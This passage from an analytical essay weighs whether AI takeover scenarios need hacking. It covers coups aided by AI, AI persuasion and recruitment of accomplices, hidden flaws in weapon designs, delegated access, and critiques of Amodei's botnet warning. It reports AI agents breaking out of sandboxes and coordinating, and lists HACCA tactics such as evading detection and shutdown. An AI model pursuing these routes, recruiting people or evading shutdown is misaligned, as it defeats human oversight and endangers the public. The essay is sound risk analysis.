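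The cyberattack in this story is one of several possible triggers, and the story doesn't require the AI systems to have launched it. Karnofsky's story of AIs that wait for a chance to act together is similar, and so is the last step of Cotra's scenario.

A takeover that seems to need no cyberattack could still involve hacking at some step, such as coordination. Systems that belong to different ministries and companies might have no permitted way to communicate, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had to misuse a shared server to communicate. But systems can act together without communicating. Depositors can start a bank run without any plan, because they all see the same news and expect each other to react. AI systems could respond to a crisis similarly, though any that moved too early would be acting alone and easy to shut down.

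The AI might also have to hack at the end, when people try to switch it off. If it already ran a military base's doors, radios and power supply, it could keep people out with the permissions it had. If engineers had kept a separate switch, it would have to break into whatever controlled that switch, which it could not do if the switch was a lever on a wall. A trusted AI can therefore take over without hacking only if people have delegated almost everything to it, including the means of stopping it.

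### A coup by a few people

Tom Davidson and his co-authors warned in 2025 that AI could help a very small group, or even one person, to seize power over a country. Coups have usually required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- Political or military leaders replace their human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
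- The leaders of an AI project secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that others will use, such as military robots.
- A few senior people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, weapons development, persuasion and hacking.

A general who replaces soldiers with loyal machines doesn't need to hack them, because the general already commands them. The head of an AI project can also make its systems secretly loyal without breaking into them, although an outsider would have to break in first. Hacking is an explicit part only of the route that relies on exclusive access to advanced AI, where it is one of several useful skills. A coup might still involve some hacking on the day, such as cutting the communications of units that stayed loyal to the government.

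A successful coup of this kind would leave humans in power, but it could turn into an AI takeover. A leader who has replaced the soldiers with machines has nobody to call on if the machines disobey. The leader also has to trust the AI to carry out the coup, which nobody can rehearse under realistic conditions. If the machines then hand over power as ordered, this is some evidence that they do what they are told, but an AI with other aims might also hand over power and wait to act later.

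### Persuading people

An AI without robots could get people to act for it. It would have to reach them, win them over, keep them quiet and make sure they did the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes this worry and quotes a 2023 prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence.

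The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026). AI models and human experts tried to change people's minds about British policies in text conversations that typically lasted about 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In a later round, AI moved opinion 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

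The canvassers also competed with AI to raise money. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

AI seems to have beaten the human debaters mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accuracy made little difference, because participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

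Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Everyone in that study had agreed to talk. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that people did not ask for, with 3,160 participants in three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Kalla concludes that studies which assign people to open conversations probably overstate the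 danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into them.

### From changing minds to recruiting accomplices

Neither experiment tested recruitment. An accomplice has to make sacrifices, perhaps break the law, keep it secret and continue for as long as the AI needs help. That is far harder than giving away part of a bonus from the same study. The fading of the persuasive effect also matters more for recruitment than for an election, where the effect only has to last until polling day. An accomplice who loses conviction after six months may go to the police. An AI could keep talking to its recruits to prevent this, but nobody has tested how well that works.

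The results on opinions may not be a good guide to what AI can get people to do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations had sizable effects on both attitudes and political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two effects were unrelated, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at producing action. An AI that changes people's minds by giving them many facts might therefore be mediocre at recruiting them.

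On the other hand, averages are a poor guide to what an AI could do if it needed only a few helpers. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections sent voters messages from AI chatbots, 1.7% of them responded. Of those, 10 to 20% kept talking for an hour or more. At the same rates, an AI that wrote to a million people would get 17,000 responses and 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. That might be plenty for an AI looking for ten accomplices, even though it would hardly affect a national election.

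Recruitment on this scale would be hard to keep secret. If 1% of the people who responded reported the conversation, the authorities would receive 170 reports. The AI would do better to approach a few carefully chosen people or hide its purpose behind an ordinary job offer. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An AI recruiter could also use manipulation, money and threats, so experiments on persuasion cover only part of what it might do.

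The covert experiment is more reassuring about the danger that a widely used chatbot could slowly turn its ordinary users into supporters by slanting its answers. But it covered only one policy, which may have come up only occasionally, and it measured the average effect on users. It provides little evidence about an AI that seeks out lonely or angry users and concentrates on them.

Tadepalli also looked for AI persuasion outside experiments and found very little. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending, yet polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. This comparison is weak evidence, because polls go wrong for many reasons and advertisements can't reply to viewers. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations is stronger evidence. None of the five operations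 it described scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. Those operations used older models, but their main problem was that they reached hardly anyone, and better arguments would not have solved it.

An AI that people already use can try to persuade them without hacking anything. One that its developer uses internally could also talk to the staff who oversee it. An AI without such access would need accounts, phone numbers and a way past identity checks, and it might have to steal these. To choose its recruits carefully, an AI would also need to know who was in debt or resented their employer. Some people reveal this in conversation, and hacking could uncover it about the rest. Persuasion can therefore work without hacking, but hacking could easily be hidden in the step of choosing the right people.

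Hackenburg and colleagues raise another possibility, which concerns human power more than AI takeover. If both sides in a political contest use the same persuasive models, the companies that make them gain influence, because they decide which positions the models will argue for. Such influence might be more useful to a small group planning a coup than to an AI, since the group could use it openly and lawfully for years.

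### New weapons and other technology

Yudkowsky's 2008 pathway and Morgan S's account both end with a new technology that people can't counter. An AI taking this route has to invent the technology, get someone to make it, test it well enough to rely on it, and use it without destroying what the AI itself needs. Hacking contributes little to inventing the technology but could matter more for making it, because an AI that isn't allowed to order materials or run equipment has to get permission, pay for help or break in.

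Governments might remove this difficulty themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to push states towards AI, since a country that relied on people for its defence could fall behind one that gave more power to machines. If a defence ministry asked an AI to design its weapons and automated factories built them, the AI would not need to break into a laboratory. It might add a hidden flaw to its designs and exploit it later to take control. That would be an intrusion, but the AI would have created the flaw while doing work that people had asked it to do.

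An AI can gain influence through technologies that aren't weapons. An AI that made a country's medicines and ran its power grid cheaply would become hard to replace, even if it never threatened anyone. Gaining influence through this kind of delegation is slower than an attack but requires less secrecy.

The main doubt about this route is still that it relies on physical work, both in the laboratory and in keeping the AI's computers running afterwards. An AI would need either reliable robots or a weapon it could use to coerce people without killing most of them.

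### What an AI can do and what people have given it

The routes without hacking all depend on access that people grant. An AI can gain control of a system by hacking it or by being useful enough that people hand over control, so greater usefulness makes up for less hacking skill, and vice versa.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a takeover requires control of 20 important systems. People have already handed over g of them, and the AI has a chance p of breaking into each of the rest, independently. Its chance of controlling all 20 is

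p^(20 − g).

The table uses invented values for a poor, a good and an excellent hacker.

| Systems handed over | p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 12% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 15 | 3% | 59% | 95% |
| 18 | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An AI that hacks poorly but has been handed 18 of the 20 systems is about twice as likely to gain control as one that hacks well but has been handed none. When people have handed over all 20, hacking skill makes no difference. These figures cover only whether an AI could gain control, not whether it would try or whether people could take control back.

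The model probably overstates the value of granted access, because people are likely to hand over the less important systems first and guard the rest most closely. The last few systems would therefore be harder to break into than the others. An AI with 18 of 20 systems might still lack the nuclear command system and the switch for its own power supply.

People can also withdraw the access they grant an AI, but only while they can manage without it. A company could stop using its advertising AI within a day, but an army might need years to train soldiers to replace its machines. In the extreme case of Christiano's 100 billion AI employees, people could no longer withdraw access.

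An AI's hacking skill and its access tend to grow together, because people give more work to capable AI and a good programmer is usually a good hacker. But an AI that used its skill too early could lose access. OpenAI removed live internet access from frontier training after its agents broke out in July and September 2026. An AI that expected people to trust it with more each year might gain more by behaving well than by hacking.

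In 2026, people had given AI agents a lot of access inside AI companies but little control over armies, power stations or factories. An AI that wanted to take over then would have started near the top of the table for most of what it needed. Hacking would matter less as people moved down the table by giving AIs more control.

### What hacking would still add

Someone who thinks hacking is central to the argument can accept that these routes exist and reply that an AI would hack anyway, because hacking makes most of them faster or safer. An AI that ran a government's offices could break into an auditor's files to learn what the auditor suspected. An AI that recruited people could read their messages to check that they had told nobody. Coup leaders could cut off the communications of units loyal to the government, and an AI developing a weapon could hide its purchase orders among another buyer's.

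Speed matters in itself because a slow route gives people longer to change their minds. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that people notice the danger and take back control. A takeover that needs ten years then has a 35% chance of succeeding, while one that needs two years has an 81% chance. If hacking accounts for that difference in speed, it more than doubles the chance of success.

The advantage disappears if hacking makes people much more alert. If the intrusions raised the yearly chance of a response from 10% to 40%, the two-year route would have a 36% chance of avoiding one, about the same as the slow route without hacking. An AI that relied on trust would therefore have good reason to save hacking for the end, when people could no longer respond in time, or not to hack at all.

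The reply is most convincing for an AI that recruits people or has to prevent a shutdown, because both tasks depend on information or controls that people are likely to keep from the AI. It is least convincing for gradual disempowerment, which may not involve any AI with a plan that hacking could speed up.

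## The objection that hacking fills gaps in the story

Most published accounts of AI takeover include some hacking, although several routes to takeover don't need it. One explanation is that hacking would be useful to the AI. A sceptic might reply that writers include it mainly to fill gaps in their stories. On this view, a writer who doesn't know how an AI would get from one step to the next can write "it hacks the system" and carry on. Readers accept this because real hackers do break into well-defended systems, so the story seems complete even though a step is missing.

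Gaps in a takeover story are unusually hard to notice when they involve hacking. Most readers know that a robot army needs factories and fuel, and they notice if a story leaves these out, but few know what an intruder needs to stay inside a hospital's network for a month. The word "hack" also covers very different achievements. An AI that "hacks" a server has to find a flaw, but one that "hacks" a bank has to move money without anyone freezing it, and one that "hacks" an army has to get armed people to obey.

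### Three versions of the objection

Critics often run three complaints together:

- Steps are missing. The writer describes the beginning and the end but not how the AI gets from one to the other.
- There are too many steps. The writer describes them all, and the whole story is unlikely because every step has to succeed.
- Nothing could count against the story. Whatever obstacle a critic raises, the writer answers that a superhuman hacker would get past it.

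A writer can answer the complaint that a takeover story lacks detail by adding more, but every added step strengthens the complaint that the story depends on too many steps. A critic who makes both complaints about the same story should therefore say how much detail would be enough.

A missing step is a fault in the argument, but it doesn't show that the event is impossible. In June 2026, a critic could fairly have asked how agents in separate sandboxes would find each other. Agents found each other that July through a server for installing software.

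### Amodei's warning

Amodei's September 2026 essay is a good test case because it is recent, prominent and brief about hacking. In it, he worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet".

Amodei gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little economic damage, but he thought a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe.

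These are reasons to think that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm might soon exist. The conclusion about "the entire internet" also requires premises about how the swarm would spread across very different systems, what it would run on and why people could not remove it. Sabin notes that Amodei gave few specifics about how this would happen.

The claim is large compared with existing botnets. According to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article about the warning, American, German and Canadian authorities acted in March 2026 against four botnets that had infected a total of over 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. Mirai, a 2016 botnet, infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and peaked at over 600,000. If about 20 billion devices are online (a round figure for illustration), the four botnets together held about one in 6,700.

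*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman publicly agreed with Amodei within hours. But Altman endorsed slower development and independent evaluators, and one can support both without believing the botnet forecast, so his agreement doesn't supply the missing premises.

### What the security professionals replied

Numa Dhamani, who called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible, told Sabin that it is more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. The phrase could mean at least four things.

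| Possible meaning | Nearest known case |
|---|---|
| Infecting more devices than any earlier botnet | Four botnets with 3 million devices between them |
| Disrupting services that most people rely on | A faulty software update in 2024 |
| Keeping a presence that nobody can remove | Agents that Hugging Face locked out after about two days |
| Commanding most of the world's connected computers | None |

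Amodei's estimate of the damage fits the second meaning better than the fourth. The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year, so $500 billion in damage would be less than half a percent of annual output. A swarm that controlled most computers could presumably do far more harm. His warning is much more plausible as a forecast of severe disruption, but such disruption would fall far short of AI takeover.

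Some security professionals thought severe disruption was already possible. Rahul Madduluri said persistent swarms could cause "many billions in damage today", pointing to the few software providers that so many organisations share. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, said thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. The 2024 update supports their view. According to the Associated Press, one security company's mistake grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, though it gave nobody control of the affected computers.

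Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and told Sabin that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show their premises or explain how the concept could become real. This is a fair criticism of the sentence about the botnet. Amodei had a good reason not to publish instructions for an attack, but he could have stated his premises without describing any technique.

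Amodei had made a similar complaint about other people in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He criticised earlier warnings about AI for sounding like religion or science fiction and for demanding extreme action without enough evidence. He also said that some arguments for takeover rest on a "hidden assumption" that an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A commenter in the online discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* replied that this was a carefully argued conclusion, not an assumption. Whoever is right, a step missing from a short version of an argument may be present in a longer one, so a critic should look for the longer one first.

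The objection also applies to reassuring stories, where "defenders will patch it" can stand in for missing steps just as easily as "the AI will hack it". *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports experts' view that familiar security and policy choices can largely control the risks. They may be right, but the Associated Press points out that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch software and build defences. A sceptic who relies on defenders should therefore say which ones will act, and how soon.

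### When many steps make a story unlikely

People who object that a takeover plan has too many steps usually multiply the probabilities of the steps. If a plan has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 3% chance. But this assumes that the AI gets only one attempt at each step, and an intruder can often try again. The plan's chances then depend on whether a failed attempt exposes the AI. The table uses invented numbers for a five-step plan in which each attempt has a 50% chance of success.

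| Attempts allowed at each step | Chance that a failure exposes the AI and ends the plan | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant | 3% |
| 5 | 0% | 85% |
| 5 | 10% | 57% |
| 5 | 50% | 13% |

The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to how likely a story is. Steps that an AI can quietly repeat, such as searching a program for flaws, reduce the chance of success much less than steps it can attempt only once, such as disabling a government's defences. But repetition doesn't help if a step is impossible.

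Defenders of takeover scenarios also answer that a scenario illustrates one of many routes. Yudkowsky and Sotala both say this about their own examples. The answer works well against the multiplication argument if the routes are different. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If all ten also depend on the same step, which has a 5% chance of being possible, the overall chance falls to about 3%.

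Many takeover stories share such a step, because the AI has to turn what it controls on networks into power over people and machines. Leaving this step vague in ten stories doesn't make any of them more convincing. The answer doesn't help with missing steps in general either, because adding more incomplete routes doesn't complete any of them.

### Predicting a stronger player

Another defence is that a weaker player can't predict a stronger one's moves but can still be confident of losing, as a chess beginner can against a grandmaster. Amodei reasoned somewhat like this in January, when he imagined AI as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

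A beginner can be confident of losing to a grandmaster because of past games, the fixed rules and the equal start. If the grandmaster began with only a king and a pawn against a full set of pieces, the beginner might well win. In noughts and crosses, even the most intelligent player can't beat a careful opponent. So to predict that the stronger player will win, we need to know something about the game and the starting position.

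Without that information, someone could use the defence for any claim. They could say that a superintelligent AI will stop the Earth from turning, and answer every doubt by saying that people are not clever enough to see how. The defence does show that "there is no way" doesn't follow from "I can't think of a way", but it gives no reason to believe in any particular outcome.

If people can't predict what a much more intelligent AI would do, they can't predict that it would hack, which is also a problem for arguments that give hacking a central place.

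The defence is stronger for narrow tasks at which AI systems have already succeeded. Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK that specialists had missed, and AI agents got through the simulated network Zero Energy by routes its designers had not intended. It is reasonable to expect success in cases like these without knowing the method. AI systems have no comparable record of holding a large part of the internet against people trying to remove them.

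In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky suggests a more useful question: how would a field respond to a huge influx of intelligent minds? A million extra scientists would speed up a science, but he expects a million extra experts to do little for political persuasion, so he doubts that a clever enough AI could talk anyone into anything. For hacking, the answer may vary by task. Hackers clearly find more flaws with more effort, but that effort may not do much to help an intruder govern what it has captured.

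### The dispute over "magic"

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face became public, an OpenAI researcher known on Twitter as Roon argued with Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, about whether AI development could be slowed down, not about hacking. Irving objected to the word "magic". In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander agreed with Irving about the word but shared Roon's doubts about one company slowing down alone.

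Alexander remembers sceptics saying that AI might become dangerous if companies could "magically" get billions of dollars of compute, scale AI up a thousand times and get rid of its false statements. Companies then got the compute, scaled AI up and significantly reduced its false statements, all by ordinary means. Calling these steps magic had made them sound impossible, though nobody had shown that they were.

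This is a good warning to critics of takeover stories, but Alexander chose examples that came true. The molecular nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's 2008 pathway still did not exist in 2026. Calling a step "magic" can mean that it breaks a known limit, that nobody knows how to do it, or only that the speaker hasn't heard how. Irving answered the charge by pointing to specific plans for a global slowdown. It is reasonable to ask writers whose AI hacks its way to power to be as specific about how it does so.

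### Predictions that came true in 2026

The defenders' best evidence is that AI systems have done some of what the defenders predicted. Astral Codex Ten calls the Hugging Face incident a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. *AI 2027* had argued that training AI to complete tasks would give it goals of this kind, and the July agents behaved much as it predicted.

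This supports the early part of the story. People who thought it far-fetched that AI agents would break into a company without being told to should now take the same writers' other predictions more seriously. It supports the later part much less, because that part relies on different abilities. Samuel Hammond, whom Astral Codex Ten cites, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a truly rogue one, which has left its servers and is trying to evade human control. The July agents fit the first description better, because the models were still running on OpenAI's machines.

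Even people worried about misalignment warned against claiming too much. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models any alignment training. If so, the incident could not show that such training fails. He feared that people who said otherwise would look foolish when more evidence came out. Astral Codex Ten calls this a useful reminder but only a guess.

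Alexander rejects the opposite inference, that the danger must be small because the first case did little harm. He points out that someone with early-stage cancer may notice only a mild cough. He is right that a mild beginning is weak reassurance. But doctors know how cancer progresses because they have seen many cases, and nobody has seen a swarm progress to a takeover.

Alexander suggests relying instead on what people already know about the harm hacking does and on the steady improvement of AI. The record of harm is less alarming than he implies. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky says cyberattacks on critical infrastructure have caused very little harm, partly because operators can usually restart their systems by hand within hours. He adds that if attacks got worse, people could disconnect more systems and check identities more strictly, which they don't do now because it is inconvenient.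 Since he works at Anthropic, he has no obvious motive to play down AI. But he was speaking a year before the attack on Hugging Face, and the improvement Alexander mentions could make past attacks a poor guide to future ones.

### What a more specific account looks like

A writer can be specific about a takeover attempt without explaining how to carry out an attack. Analysts who study HACCAs do this by naming five tactics that such an agent would need to operate independently:

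1. Establish and maintain infrastructure.
2. Coordinate, command and control.
3. Acquire compute and financial resources.
4. Evade detection and shutdown.
5. Adapt and improve capabilities.

The claim that a swarm takes over the internet is hard to test as a whole, but each tactic can be tested separately. The July agents coordinated well, but they relied on OpenAI's machines and made little effort to hide from people. Their behavior therefore supports Amodei's extrapolation most on coordination, and much less on resources and survival. The list of tactics fills a gap in the middle of a takeover story, but the end is still missing because the list doesn't cover what a HACCA could do to the world once it had mastered all five.

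Anthony Aguirre's suggestion that an AI could move to a cloud company's machines is also more specific than Amodei's forecast. John Thickstun thinks such a spread is unrealistic, but he told the Associated Press he would be more worried if there were theoretical evidence that such a model could copy itself onto other systems. Aguirre and Thickstun disagree about a specific step that researchers could investigate.

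Amodei's forecast, which covers about March to September 2027, is harder to check. He wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet, so he could still be right if none has done so by the end of that period. Slower development or better security might also have prevented a takeover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes the size of AI's risks as something people can change by their choices. That view is sensible, but it means that the absence of a takeover would neither confirm nor refute the forecast. Better evidence would come from releasing a swarm on an isolated copy of many different networks while skilled defenders try to remove it.

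### Telling an argument from a plot device

A reader can put six questions to any account in which an AI hacks its way to power.

1. What does each intrusion reach, and what can the AI do afterwards that it couldn't do before? "It hacks the military" answers neither part.
2. Would the story explain any less if "hacks" became "uses magic"? If not, the word is only covering a gap.
3. What can't the AI hack? A writer who can't name anything, even a disconnected machine or a switch on a wall, has made the ability unlimited.
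4. What do the defenders do in the meantime? In a serious account they notice some intrusions, repair some systems and have AI of their own.
5. Which steps have hackers or AI agents already carried out, and which are extrapolations? Karnofsky asks whether a threat is a logical extension of a real one, or whether the same argument would have justified alarm 50 years ago. Amodei's warning does fairly well here, since nobody could have cited a swarm like July's before 2026.
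6. What could people observe beforehand that would make the story less likely? If the writer would treat a successful defence, a failed attack and a year without attacks all as signs that the AI is biding its time, no evidence can count against the story.
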